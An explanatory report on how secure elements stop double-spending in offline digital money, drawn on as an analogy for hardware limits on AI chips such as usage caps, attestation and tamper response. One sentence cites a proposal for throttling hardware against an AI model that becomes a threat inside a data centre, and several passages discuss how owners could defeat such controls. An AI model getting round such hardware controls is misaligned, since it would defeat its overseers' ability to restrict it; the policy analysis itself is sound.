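# Secure Elements in Offline Payments and Hardware-Enforced Limits on AI Chips

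## Secure elements, offline money and the proposal to limit AI chips

A secure element is a small chip that keeps cryptographic keys secret and runs a few programs correctly even when the person holding it is hostile. Bank cards contain one, and so do some SIM cards and smartphones. In a stored-value card or an offline electronic wallet, the chip records how much money the holder has, and the record must stay accurate even though the holder would profit from changing it.

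Researchers have proposed something similar for AI chips, the data-centre processors that train and run large AI models. A chip might stop after a set amount of computing, send a signed report about itself to a regulator, or disable itself when someone opens it. The company or state that bought the chip may not want it to do any of these things. In both fields, a device has to enforce a rule even though the person or organisation holding it gains by breaking that rule. Smartcard makers have worked on this problem for about thirty years, with mixed results.

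### Why money that is only data needs a guard

Electronic money is data, either a balance or a string of digits that stands for a coin, and anyone who can read data can copy it perfectly. Online payments avoid this problem because the bank keeps the ledger. A payment counts only after the bank has moved the money between accounts, and the bank refuses a second payment from an empty account.

Someone who receives an offline payment can't check it with the bank. Suppose Ana has €50 in an offline wallet. She pays it to Ben in a mountain hut with no reception, then later pays Carla with the same €50. Carla's phone can check that the money is genuine and that Ana's wallet approved the payment. But it can't check whether Ana has already spent the money, because the only records of the first payment are on Ana's and Ben's devices. Paying two people with the same electronic money is called double-spending.

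*Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments* (2026), by Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel of Germany's central bank, describes double-spending as a structural risk of any digital currency that people can receive and pass on while offline. The issuer usually discovers the fraud later, through reconciliation, when the wallets reconnect and it compares their offline records with its own. By then Ana has the goods. They argue that until reconciliation, Ana's device has to fill the role that the central bank plays online.

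### Inside a secure element

*Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), describes the typical smartcard chip as a complete computer on at most 25 square millimetres of silicon. Permanent memory holds the program. Rewritable memory holds the keys, the account number, and counters for stored value and wrong PIN attempts, and a small working memory holds intermediate results. The better chips add a circuit for cryptography and a random number generator. Some also have sensors, such as a fine wire mesh across the surface; if the chip detects a break in the mesh, it overwrites its keys.

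The contacts to the outside are few: power, a clock signal, a reset line and one serial port. Much of the security depends on that narrow interface. A shop terminal can send a request and get an answer, but a well-designed chip has no command that hands over a key. (The power, on the other hand, comes from whoever is holding the card.)

Many phones have a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a larger processor that offers weaker protection than a secure element. *A handbook for offline payments with CBDC* (2023), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, rates these environments as more versatile than secure elements but less resistant to tampering. (CBDC stands for central bank digital currency, electronic money that a central bank issues.) The difference matters for AI chips because several proposals rely on trusted execution environments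 inside very large processors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the obstacles to robust security features in high-performance chips as major and inherent.

The chip mainly guards secret keys, which are long numbers. For public-key signatures, a device has a private key, which produces signatures and never leaves the chip, and a related public key, which anyone can use to check them. Each signature is valid for only one message, so the check fails if somebody changes "€5" to "€50". Ben's phone must also verify that the public key belongs to a real wallet, so the issuer signs each wallet's public key in advance. The phone then needs only the issuer's public key to check everything offline.

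Devices with less powerful processors can use shared secret keys instead. Both sides hold the same key and use it to compute a short code for each message. Anyone who can check a message can therefore also forge one, and the damage from one compromised device depends largely on how many others share its key. Anderson writes that pay-television cards often held one key common to all subscribers, so a single compromise let an attacker make counterfeit cards in quantity. Someone who breaks a bank card, by contrast, can steal only from that one account.

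Neither kind of key stops an owner from restoring an earlier state of the wallet. Ana could save the complete state of her wallet, spend the money, and then restore the saved state with the €50 still in it. The defence is a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only move one way. The chip advances the counter at every payment and records the new value with the balance. If Ana restores the old balance, the value recorded with it won't match the counter, and the chip can refuse to continue. This works only if she cannot also reset the counter.

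Everything above depends on Ana not having full control of her wallet. A signature proves that a wallet approved a payment, but a wallet she fully controlled could approve two payments with the same money. Guiraud and colleagues conclude that neither signatures nor more elaborate cryptography can prevent double-spending offline, and they rely on secure hardware or an equivalent to do so.

### How the hardware can fail

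Cloning means copying a device's keys and data so that another device can impersonate it. Two copies of Ana's wallet can each spend the same €50, and neither Ben nor Carla can tell which is the original. A side channel leaks information about a secret through power use, radio emissions or timing. For example, a neighbour who watches a house's electricity meter can guess when the family is away without looking inside.

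A class break is a failure found in one unit that applies to every unit of the same design. Anderson's example is the remote car key. Once people had reverse-engineered certain models, thieves did not have to study each car, and car theft rose notably. Because of class breaks, an attacker may sensibly spend far more on breaking one card than the card contains. Class breaks also hurt some industries more than others. An issuer can replace smartcards fairly quickly and cheaply, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a flawed security feature in AI chips could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

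Against physical attack, engineers distinguish several properties that everyday speech tends to merge:

- A tamper-resistant object is hard to open or alter, like a safe.
- A tamper-evident object shows afterwards that someone opened or altered it. The foil under the cap of a new medicine bottle keeps nobody out, but the next person can see that it is torn.
- A tamper-responsive object erases its keys or disables itself when it senses an attack. Some cash boxes work on this principle and stain the banknotes with ink when a robber forces the lid.

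One device can have all of these properties. The modules in which banks keep their master keys were among the early tamper-responsive computers. Their makers ran the key memory's power supply through switches in the lid, so opening the lid wiped the keys, even when a technician opened it to change the batteries.

Tamper evidence is most useful when someone will inspect the device afterwards. In offline payments it is worth little at the moment of sale, because a payee in a mountain hut won't examine Ana's card under a microscope. Data centres can be inspected, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that tamper-evident AI chips could be secure enough wherever inspectors can visit from time to time. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) treats them as a relatively feasible early step, with full tamper-proofing to come later.

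### When the owner is the attacker

Most security hardware protects its owner. If a thief takes a bank card, the chip and PIN protect the person who lost it, and the thief can try to use the card only until that person notices the loss. A device that holds offline money must instead resist attacks by its lawful holder, a situation called "owner as attacker" in this report.

*Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999) gave an early account of why this is so much harder. The paper distinguishes the cardholder from the data owner. Cardholders own the data on a card that carries their own digital certificates, but the issuer owns the data on an electronic-cash card, and a cardholder who can change the stored value "can effectively mint money". Such a cardholder has no deadline and can take the card to a laboratory, run any experiments, and destroy a few more cards to learn how they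 work. BIS also assumes in its handbook that an attacker who possesses the device may have unlimited time and may go unnoticed.

Guiraud and colleagues say secure hardware is meant to cancel this advantage. Ideally, Ana would find it as hard to cheat with her own wallet as to steal from a stranger's. But everyone must then trust the manufacturer as well as the central bank. They write that, in most cases, the manufacturer could in principle double-spend as much as it liked.

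Schneier and Shostack's preferred remedy was to make the cardholder and the data owner the same person. This is not possible with fully offline money, or when a regulator wants to limit a chip that belongs to somebody else.

The distinction also affects how much weight a good security record deserves, since a chip may have gone unbroken only because nobody had a reason to break it. In 1986 Anderson, then a banker, asked a smartcard salesman why the product was secure, and the salesman replied that the machinery for making the cards cost $20 million. Industry executives later told him that until about 1995 no customer would pay for serious security. This hardly mattered for SIM cards, because hacking his own SIM would only have let Anderson charge calls to his own account. But satellite television broadcasters often held film rights for only one or two countries and could not sell cards elsewhere,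 so viewers abroad were ready to pay for forged cards, and capable people started working on forging them.

CNAS argues that the technology for governing AI chips largely exists. Its examples are the iPhone's security chip, which blocks unauthorised apps; Google's remote checks on chips in its own data centres; and the security modules that stop cheating in video games. Google, however, owns the chips and also sets the rules for them. The iPhone and the games are closer to the case of AI chips, because some owners do want to run forbidden software, but few of them have a laboratory for attacking the hardware. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of these mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

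### Why governments and researchers want limits on AI chips

Most practical interest comes from export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers have repeatedly got around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

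Once a chip has left the country, officials have no reliable way to learn who holds it or what it is doing. CNAS argues that export controls therefore apply to every buyer in a category, including harmless ones. If a chip stopped working for an unauthorized user, the rules could be narrower.

So far the US government has mostly added rules. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict AI chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and to require licences for five more countries. Congress has come closer to regulating the chips themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted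 a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. By November negotiators were discussing the bill as part of the annual defence act. But the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. Periodic on-site audits would count, so the bill could become law without changing any chip's hardware.

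Another purpose is to oversee training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. CNAS suggested in January 2024 that chips could let a developer prove how much computing a run had used without handing over code or data. It had in mind a 2023 presidential order that required developers to report runs above a threshold. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The most ambitious purpose is to check compliance with international agreements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) compares the possible effects of AI on international security with those of nuclear technology, and proposes hardware that would let states make promises about their chips that other states could verify. The chip owner trying to defeat the hardware may then be a government.

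Unlike proposals that guard against the chip's owner, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) addresses an AI model that becomes a threat from inside the data centre. In that case, the owner would presumably want a chip that could slow the model down.

The mechanisms most relevant to a hostile owner are usage caps, attestation and tamper response. A usage cap limits how much computing a chip may do before it needs new permission. That permission can be a compute licence, a signed message that expires and without which the chip stops or slows. Proposed designs range from a meter that uses up a prepaid licence to the thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). The metered design works much like a stored-value card that holds computing instead of money. An owner who could return the chip to an earlier state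 could spend the same licence twice.

Attestation is a report about a device's identity and software, signed with a key held inside the device. Like the signature on an offline payment, it fails if someone extracts the key, because they can then sign anything. Tamper response is supposed to prevent this by erasing the keys or disabling the chip when someone breaks in.

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the technical gaps, including those in physical security, in 18 months to four years of work. By July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* reported that mechanisms for enforcement, as opposed to monitoring, were still largely policy proposals rather than buildable designs.

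The hardware would not have to be perfect. According to BIS, vendors of offline payment systems try to make an attack cost more than it yields. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adopts a similar standard for AI chips. For most adversaries, circumvention should cost more than compliance, and the strongest, such as a state attacking its own chips, should at least leave evidence that inspectors can find. Payment systems can make that standard easier to meet with a holding limit, which caps the money in an offline wallet and so keeps the gain from breaking any one wallet small. A usage cap on an AI chip does not obviously have the same effect, because an owner who defeats it can use the chip's full computing capacity for the rest of its working life.

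## How an offline payment works and how double-spending is prevented

Offline payment systems differ between vendors, but the core of a payment is much the same in most of them. Each device checks that the other is genuine, and then they exchange signed messages, according to a BIS handbook that draws on interviews with vendors. Suppose Ana loads €5 onto her phone at home. She then pays it to Ben in the mountain hut, and Ben pays it to Carla, while none of the three phones has reception. A simplified protocol for these payments shows what each chip has to store and check.

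### Five euros from Ana to Ben to Carla

Each phone has a secure element that holds a private key, a certificate (the issuer's signature on the matching public key) and the issuer's public key. It also stores a balance and a monotonic counter, both starting at zero.

Ana needs a connection to load the money. Her payment provider takes €5 from her account, and the issuer sends her chip a signed message worth €5. The chip checks the signature, raises its balance to €5 and moves its counter from 0 to 1. The issuer must also subtract the €5 from Ana's online balance. BIS warns that if a system does not separate the two balances, a user may be able to spend the same money once online and once offline.

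In the hut, Ana and Ben hold their phones together and the payment runs as follows:

1. The chips authenticate each other. Each sends its certificate and a fresh random number, and signs the number it receives. Ben's chip can now confirm that the issuer approved Ana's public key and that her chip holds the matching private key. A recording of an earlier exchange would fail, because it would contain the wrong random number.
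2. Ben's chip requests €5 and attaches a new reference number. Ana approves the payment, for instance with a PIN.
3. Ana's chip checks that its balance covers the amount. It lowers the balance to €0, moves its counter to 2 and stores a record of the unfinished payment.
4. Only then does Ana's chip release a signed message that transfers €5 to Ben's wallet. The message includes Ben's reference number and the new value of Ana's counter.
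5. Ben's chip checks the signature, the recipient and the reference number. If they are all correct, it raises its balance to €5, moves its counter to 1, closes the request and returns a signed receipt.
6. Ana's chip checks the receipt and deletes its record of the unfinished payment.

Ben and Carla go through the same steps, with Ben's chip now signing as the payer. Ana's phone isn't involved and can be switched off. When Carla is back in range, she redeems the money. Her chip lowers its balance to €0 and sends the issuer a signed message, and €5 arrives in her account.

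| Event | Ana's chip | Ben's chip | Carla's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana loads €5 | €5, counter 1 | €0, counter 0 | €0, counter 0 |
| Ana's chip makes the debit | €0, counter 2, payment to Ben unfinished | €0, counter 0, request open | €0, counter 0 |
| Ben's chip accepts the message | €0, counter 2, payment to Ben unfinished | €5, counter 1 | €0, counter 0 |
| Ana's chip gets the receipt | €0, counter 2 | €5, counter 1 | €0, counter 0 |
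| Ben pays Carla | €0, counter 2 | €0, counter 2 | €5, counter 1 |
| Carla redeems the money | €0, counter 2 | €0, counter 2 | €0, counter 2 |

Mutual authentication does not prove that the two phones are close together. Tibor Jager's *The Digital Euro and Its Token-Based Offline Modality* (2025), an expert opinion for the European Data Protection Board, explains that an attacker can put a relay next to each device and forward the messages over a fast connection. Car thieves use the same trick to extend the signal of a key inside the house. A relay doesn't create money, but it could let Ana pay somebody on another continent, even though the proposed EU law defines an offline payment as one made in physical proximity. Timing the replies can in principle expose a relay, but Jager writes that ordinary phones add unpredictable delays of their own, so the method is hard to make reliable.

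### The check that stops Ana from paying twice

Suppose Ana now tries to pay Carla with the €5 she has already given to Ben. The attempt fails at step 3, because Ana's chip has a balance of €0 and will not sign. This check takes place inside the device of the person who wants to cheat, and Carla's chip can't do it instead.

The payees' chips catch cruder attempts. If Ana's phone sends Carla a copy of the message it sent Ben, Carla's chip rejects it because it names another recipient. If Ana's phone sends the copy to Ben again, his chip rejects it because it has already closed that reference number. BIS writes that a well-designed protocol should ensure that the payee's wallet rejects attempts at double-spending. The wallet can do this for replayed messages, but if Ana controlled her own chip, she could sign a new message for each payee with a plausible counter value. According to the handbook,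 trust in an offline system rests partly on the tamper resistance of the user's device.

### Interrupted payments and lost phones

Between steps 3 and 5, the €5 is on neither phone. If the phones lose contact then, Ana has paid and Ben has received nothing. BIS calls this a torn transaction and says every design has such a moment. Designers accept it because the reverse order would be worse. If Ben's chip added the €5 before Ana's chip deducted it, Ana could pull her phone away in between, and both would have the €5.

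Ana's chip keeps the record of the unfinished payment and, if the phones reconnect, resends exactly the same message. Ben's chip accepts the message if the first copy never arrived, and otherwise resends its receipt. Ana's chip can't safely refund her just because no receipt has arrived, since it can't distinguish a lost payment message from a lost receipt. If only the receipt was lost, Ben already has his €5, and a refund would create another €5. If technical recovery fails, BIS regards compensation as a policy matter for the central bank.

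Lost phones raise a similar problem. If the issuer refunds everyone who reports a loss, Ana can hide her phone, collect the refund and then spend the money offline. An owner cannot prove that a phone is lost, and the issuer cannot block a device that never connects. Guiraud and colleagues conclude that an offline currency cannot be entirely immune to double-spending and also let users recover lost funds. They cite an earlier description of this as a trilemma, where a system can have at most two of three properties: offline payment, no double-spending, and money that survives the loss of the device. BIS notes that a broken phone is easier to deal with because the owner can show it as evidence.

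### Balances and tokens

Ana's chip in this example stores a balance, which is a single number. A payment lowers the number in one chip and raises it in another. The design is compact and handles any amount, but the €5 has no identity of its own. If Ana somehow raised her balance without loading money, the false €5 would mix with genuine money in Ben's chip, and nobody could pick it out afterwards. In Hupel's *Beyond Secure Elements* (2025), slides from the security company Giesecke+Devrient, this difficulty of "ringfencing" fraud appears as a drawback of account-based systems. (The company sells digital-cash technology, so it has an interest in the comparison.)

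A token is a digital coin of fixed value that the issuer creates and signs and the wallet stores. In one common form, when Ana pays Ben, her chip adds a signed statement that the coin now belongs to Ben and removes the coin from its own store. Ben's chip does the same when he pays Carla. Carla's chip can then check the issuer's signature, followed by every transfer since Ana.

The issuer's signature prevents forgery, since Ana cannot create a new coin without the issuer's private key, but it does not prevent copying. Jager separates forgery from copying because a copied coin still has a valid signature, so two payees who receive copies will both find it genuine. Tokens do provide evidence of double-spending afterwards, because the issuer receives the same coin twice when the payees redeem their copies. Some designs can then identify who spent it twice.

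A coin that carries its own history as evidence grows with every offline payment, which Guiraud and colleagues treat as unavoidable. BIS adds that a device will eventually run out of storage and have to go online to unload the records. Coins also have fixed values, so Ana cannot pay €3 with one €5 coin unless the system lets her wallet split it or Ben's wallet return €2. If the issuer has to replace the cryptography, it cannot update a wallet that stays offline for years, so Hupel suggests that wallets and tokens may need to evolve separately.

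The models overlap. BIS decided not to sort products into account-based and token-based ones, because most are either or both. A balance can also travel with a record of earlier payments. Descriptions of the digital euro also differ. *Digital Euro* (2026), a research paper written as an FAQ, describes the offline version as a token on secure hardware. GeekRadar's *The digital euro's offline test comes down to the second payment* (2026), which relies on the European Central Bank's technical description, presents a payment as lowering one balance and raising another.

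Whether Ben can pass the money on at once is a separate design choice. In what BIS calls a staged offline system, Ben must connect before he can spend what Ana gave him. Jager suggests a wallet with two balances. The user can spend the first, which holds money from the bank, while offline. The second holds money received from other people and stays frozen until a bank has settled it. Ana could still pay both Ben and Carla with the same €5, but they couldn't pass the false money on. Jager thinks this restriction might make the hardware requirements less demanding.

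### Why cryptography alone cannot stop a restored wallet

Guiraud and colleagues describe three ways an owner might double-spend: making the wallet sign payments that break the rules, cloning it (even without being able to read its contents), or rolling it back to an earlier state.

Rollback shows most clearly why stronger cryptography does not prevent double-spending. If Ana's wallet is ordinary software, she can save a copy while it holds €5, pay Ben, and then restore the copy. Encryption doesn't stop her, because she can copy a file without reading it. A signature on the balance doesn't stop her either, because the wallet held €5 when it signed. A counter in the same storage returns to its old value too. The restored wallet is bit-for-bit identical to one that has never paid Ben, so no calculation on its contents can distinguish the two.

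Jager reaches a related limit through the CAP theorem, a result about networks of computers. It concerns three properties:

- Consistency means that all devices have the same view of the data.
- Availability means that every request gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that the system keeps working when connections fail.

According to the theorem, a network cannot guarantee all three at once. An offline currency has to complete payments without a connection, so it needs availability and partition tolerance and must give up consistency. Until Ben and Carla reconnect, both can hold what appears to be the same €5. The theorem applies only to systems in which devices can rely only on the messages they exchange. Secure hardware falls outside that model because Carla can rely on Ana's chip to follow the rules even though she cannot ask the bank. Jager adds that his reasoning about offline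 money would hold even if the theorem were flawed.

The secure element adds storage that Ana can use but cannot copy, rewrite or roll back. If she restored her earlier €5 balance, it would carry counter value 1, but the chip's counter would be at 2. The chip would also keep her private key away from any program that might sign a payment without first debiting her balance.

These demands go beyond what most secure chips have had to do. Jager points out that standard security hardware mainly keeps keys secret. He considers it significantly harder to enforce the full logic of a payment, or to ensure that nobody transfers the same value twice, against a skilled user who has the device at home. Hardware that stores keys well enough may therefore be inadequate for offline money. A usage cap on an AI chip also depends on what has already happened, so a chip's good record in guarding keys would not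 show whether it could enforce a cap. Guiraud and colleagues call for more research into hardware that resists cloning and rollback, and write that there is never a guarantee against cloning.

### The three objectives in the Bundesbank paper

An offline currency faces other risks besides double-spending. Guiraud and colleagues at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, organise the problem around three objectives and match each with the technique that serves it best.

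They call the first objective access control security, which means that nobody can spend Ben's money without access to his device. Digital signatures provide it equally well online and offline. Security against depositor misbehaviour means that Ben cannot cheat with his own wallet, and this is what secure hardware is for. The last objective, privacy by design, limits what the central bank and other users can learn from a payment. They recommend two cryptographic techniques for this. With a blind signature, the issuer signs a coin without seeing its contents and so cannot recognise it when it returns. A zero-knowledge proof lets a wallet show that a payment is valid without revealing, for example, who is paying.

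The paper then applies this scheme to five published designs. A 1990 electronic-cash proposal by the cryptographer David Chaum and his co-authors protects the payer's privacy but relies on catching double-spenders afterwards. A 2020 design from Visa's researchers keeps balances and signing inside a trusted execution environment and does not discuss privacy. Another design uses monotonic counters and a spending deadline, but its coins carry a history that exposes earlier payments. PayOff, a more recent scheme, combines secure hardware with zero-knowledge proofs. Guiraud and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration of their framework, not a test of it, but they find that the designs without secure hardware can at most trace double-spending after it has happened.

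They also argue that the techniques for the three objectives interfere little with each other. That seems right for preventing fraud, since a chip can make the debit whether or not the payment is private. It is less clearly right for detecting fraud. BIS warns that monitoring becomes difficult when no ledger records the offline payments, and strong privacy removes information that could reveal a broken chip, so a more private system depends more on its hardware staying secure.

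### Secure elements, phone processors and software wallets

A wallet can run in three kinds of place, and BIS ranks secure elements as the most tamper-resistant. They are generally certified to a high level of security, including against physical and side-channel attacks. But they are fairly expensive, and not every phone has one. Guiraud and colleagues note that a zero-knowledge proof may take several seconds on a secure element, which is a long time to hold two phones together.

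A trusted execution environment uses the phone's processor, so it can run larger programs. However, its defence against side-channel attacks and against an owner who has removed the maker's restrictions depends partly on measures elsewhere in the device. It is certified to lower levels of security, and the wallet app needs separate testing.

Software-only wallets need no special component, and in poorer countries they may be the only kind that most people's phones can run. They protect keys with methods such as white-box cryptography, which hides a key inside code that is deliberately hard to analyze. BIS rates their tamper resistance as typically the lowest of the three. Providers commonly make these wallets fetch new keys periodically, which limits how long a stolen key is useful but requires the wallet to go online. Rollback is a more fundamental weakness, because without hardware support,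 software cannot store a counter that the owner is unable to reset to an earlier value.

Many products combine these approaches, for instance by using a secure element when the phone has one. But if every wallet can pay every other, a payee has to accept money from the weakest type of wallet the issuer allows.

### Mondex, chip-to-chip money in the 1990s

Passing money directly from chip to chip is an old idea. The British bank NatWest developed Mondex, a smartcard that stored a balance and could transfer money to another card through a small reader. A public trial began in Swindon, England, in 1995, and others followed, including one in Guelph, Ontario, and one on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Mastercard bought a majority stake in the venture, but Mondex never came into general use.

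BIS classes Mondex money as unaccounted, meaning no ledger recorded individual payments, and notes that the system could recover lost value automatically. Most of its European rivals had more cautious designs. Proton in Belgium and Chipknip in the Netherlands, for example, kept accounts of what each card should contain, and merchants had to settle online before they could use the money.

BIS draws mainly commercial lessons from the electronic purses of that decade. Many struggled to attract customers and shops at the same time and to earn enough for the banks in between. They also had trouble being more convenient than cash before contactless cards and smartphones existed. Mondex is therefore fairly weak evidence on whether chips can protect a currency that millions of people use every day. It did show that people could pay each other from chip to chip, but criminals have much less reason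 to attack a small trial than a national currency.

### The offline digital euro in December 2026

The largest current attempt is the digital euro, which the European Central Bank (ECB) is developing with the national central banks of the euro area. It would have an online and an offline version on separate technical systems. The ECB's *Introduction to offline digital euro* (2026), slides from March, shows the offline version as an applet, a small program that runs on a phone's secure element. Payments would be final at once, and the recipient could spend the money again while offline, as Ben does when he pays Carla. Money-laundering checks would take place only when users load or redeem money. The ECB has thus chosen the most demanding combination, in which money can change hands many times offline and the central bank sees little of these payments.

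A digital euro pilot is due to start in the second half of 2027. The ECB's *FAQs on the digital euro pilot* (2026) describe it as a limited practical exercise, and the ECB's *Digital euro progress report* (2026) of 2 December has the latest details. The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) reports that the users will be staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks, and that 36 payment service providers will take part. The "beta digital euro" they use will not be legal tender.

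Pitz's *An echten Zentralbanker:innen getestet* (2026), an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, adds that the pilot will run for twelve months, with an option for six more. Participants will test offline payments only between individuals, while payments at a shop's till will need an internet connection. Pitz finds this surprising because resilience to power cuts and cyberattacks is one reason for having an offline version. The pilot can show whether torn transactions are rare and whether people understand their two balances, but much less about owners who attack their own wallets, since central bank employees have little to gain from stealing test money and much to lose.

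The digital euro law is still being negotiated. The Bundesbank's *The digital euro* (2026) reports that the ECB moved the project into its next phase on 29 October 2025, and that the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position on 19 December 2025. The European Parliament has since adopted its position, and the two institutions are working out a final text with the European Commission. On 26 November 2026, euro-area leaders repeated their goal of an agreement by the end of the year, according to GeekRadar. If negotiators meet that deadline, the ECB plans to introduce the currency in 2029, though its Governing Council would still have to decide whether to issue it.

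The ECB can write the applet, but phone makers decide who may install software on their secure elements. In Payment Expert's *inside the plans for the digital euro* (March 2026), an interviewee, Sointu, says that Apple has not opened its secure element to others "in any shape or form" inside Europe. A regulator that wanted to limit AI chips would likewise depend on the companies that design them.

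Article 33 of the Commission's draft law would impose duties on companies that control the relevant phone hardware and operating systems, according to *To get the digital euro's governance right* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The ECB's slides also include a smartcard, which could hold offline money without any phone maker's permission.

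## What limits the damage when a payment chip is broken

Offline payments rely on a chip in the payer's phone or card to prevent double-spending. Researchers have broken certified chips before, so designers look for safeguards that still work after a payer has broken the chip in her own wallet. Some identify her afterwards, while others limit how much false money she can pass on, or for how long.

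### Coins that reveal who spent them twice

The oldest of these safeguards doesn't need a secure chip. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990), first presented in 1988, described a coin that keeps the payer anonymous if she spends it once but reveals her account number if she spends it twice.

The scheme splits her account number into two halves that are useless separately. Let I be the account number in binary, and let a be a random string of the same length. The halves are a and a XOR I, where XOR compares two strings digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If I is 1011 and a is 0110, then a XOR I is 1101. Neither half alone reveals anything about I, because 0110 was chosen at random and every possible account number gives 1101 for some value of a. Anyone who has both halves can XOR them to get 1011.

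A coin contains n such pairs, each with a different a. Ana seals both halves of every pair with a one-way function, so she can open a half later but can't change it. The coin then works as follows:

1. Ana prepares 2n sealed pairs and sends them to the bank in disguised form.
2. The bank picks n of them at random, has Ana open them and checks that they contain her real account number. It signs the other n unseen and takes a dollar from her account.
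3. Ana gives Ben the coin. Ben checks the bank's signature and sends her n random bits. For each 1, Ana opens a. For each 0, she opens a XOR I.
4. Ben checks that the opened halves match the seals, and later deposits the coin together with her answers.

The disguise in the first step is a blind signature. The bank signs by taking a cube root modulo a large number N, which only the bank can do because only it knows the prime factors of N. Ana multiplies each sealed pair f by r³, where r is a random number. The cube root of r³·f is r times the cube root of f, so she divides the bank's result by r and has a valid signature on a number the bank has never seen.

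Suppose Ana spends the same coin again with Carla, who sends n random bits of her own. Wherever Carla's bit differs from Ben's, Ana has to open the other half of the pair, and a single difference lets the bank compute her account number after both deposits. Ana escapes only if all n bits agree. Each agrees with probability 1/2, so her chance is 2⁻ⁿ, or one in 1,048,576 for n = 20. She can't improve her odds by hiding false account numbers in some of the pairs, because each false pair has at most a 1/2 chance of escaping the bank's inspection, which is no better than the chance that Ben's and Carla's bits agree on a genuine pair.

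Chaum and colleagues found that Ana can cheat in this basic version if Carla is a dishonest shopkeeper. Ana can tell Carla which bits Ben sent, and Carla can submit the same answers as Ben. The bank then knows that Ben or Carla is lying but can't tell which, and it can't trace Ana. Their remedy is to give each shop its own fixed string of bits, with any two strings differing in many places, and to keep some other bits random so that Ana can't reuse the coin in the same shop.

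The other weakness is that the bank can frame Ana. To prevent this, Ana adds random values to the account number in each pair and signs a sealed version of these values at withdrawal. The bank sees n of them during its inspection, so it must produce at least n + 1 to prove that she cheated.

The mathematics does not limit how many copies Ana can spend before the first two deposits arrive. By the time the bank has her name, she may have no money left to recover. Chaum and colleagues also showed how to link all the coins from one withdrawal, so that shops can refuse her remaining coins once she has cheated. But this weakens her privacy, because it then lasts only as long as nobody breaks the cryptography.

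### A bank's chip inside the owner's wallet

In 1992, Chaum and Torben Pedersen described a way to prevent double-spending as well as detect it. The bank puts a tamper-resistant chip, called an observer, inside a wallet that otherwise belongs to the user. Each payment needs both the observer and the user's computer, and the observer takes part only once for each coin. All its messages pass through the user's computer, which can check and randomise them so that the chip can't secretly send the bank information about who is paying whom.

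Stefan Brands built observers into an offline cash system in 1993. *Stefan Brands' System of Digital Cash* (Grabbe, 1997) explains that the observer prevents double-spending and that revealing the user's identity is a backup if the observer fails.

Brands also replaced the n pairs with algebra. In simplified form, the shop sends a large number d, and the wallet returns r₁ = d·u·s + x₁ and r₂ = d·s + x₂, all modulo a large prime. Here u is Ana's identity, and s, x₁ and x₂ are secrets that belong to the coin. One payment gives the bank two equations with four unknowns. A second payment with the same coin and a different d gives two more equations in the same unknowns. The bank subtracts the first answers from the second, which removes x₁ and x₂. It then divides the change in r₁ by the change in r₂, which leaves u.

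*Secure and Privacy-preserving CBDC Offline Payments using a Secure Element* (Androulaki, De Caro et al., 2024) combines the same two defences for money that people can pass on while offline. The secure element only deletes a token once its owner has spent it and produces a simple signature. The phone does the heavy cryptography, which needs no secret keys. In the paper's tests, a smartcard took less than 400 milliseconds to authorise a payment, not counting the phone's work.

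Each token carries the history of its payments, with the payers' identities encrypted for an auditor. Suppose two copies of a token are deposited, one that went from Ana to Ben to Carla and another that went from Ana to Dario. The histories match up to Ana and then differ, so the auditor decrypts only her identity. Users must trust the auditor, because its key could reveal the payers in any payment it sees, and the design assumes that it uses the key only on fraudulent ones. In the 1988 scheme, nobody can identify a payer who spends each coin once.

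Androulaki and colleagues compare the secure element to the hologram on a banknote, which makes successful fraud rare but not impossible. They expect identification, with suitable penalties, to discourage individuals but not a state that wants to damage confidence in a currency, so the system still depends mostly on the chip for protection against such a state.

### What a holding limit does and doesn't limit

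Central banks can also limit the amounts involved. *Balancing Compliance and Privacy in Offline CBDC Transactions* (Michalopoulos, Mack and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which a smartcard enforces a maximum balance, a maximum payment and a maximum total of payments. The card has to connect to a bank's terminal from time to time. The terminal collects the card's balance history, and its transaction log if the rules require it, and then resets the limits. A user who has spent the full allowance has to reconnect before paying again.

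A holding limit restricts how much a thief can get from a stolen wallet. It does much less against an owner who has broken the wallet's chip, because that same chip checks the limit. If the limit is €500, a broken chip can report a balance of €500 after every payment, however much the owner has spent. *On the Operational Resilience of CBDC* (2025) warns that a single compromised device could in general create and spend counterfeit money without restriction, for instance by sending it to an accomplice's device.

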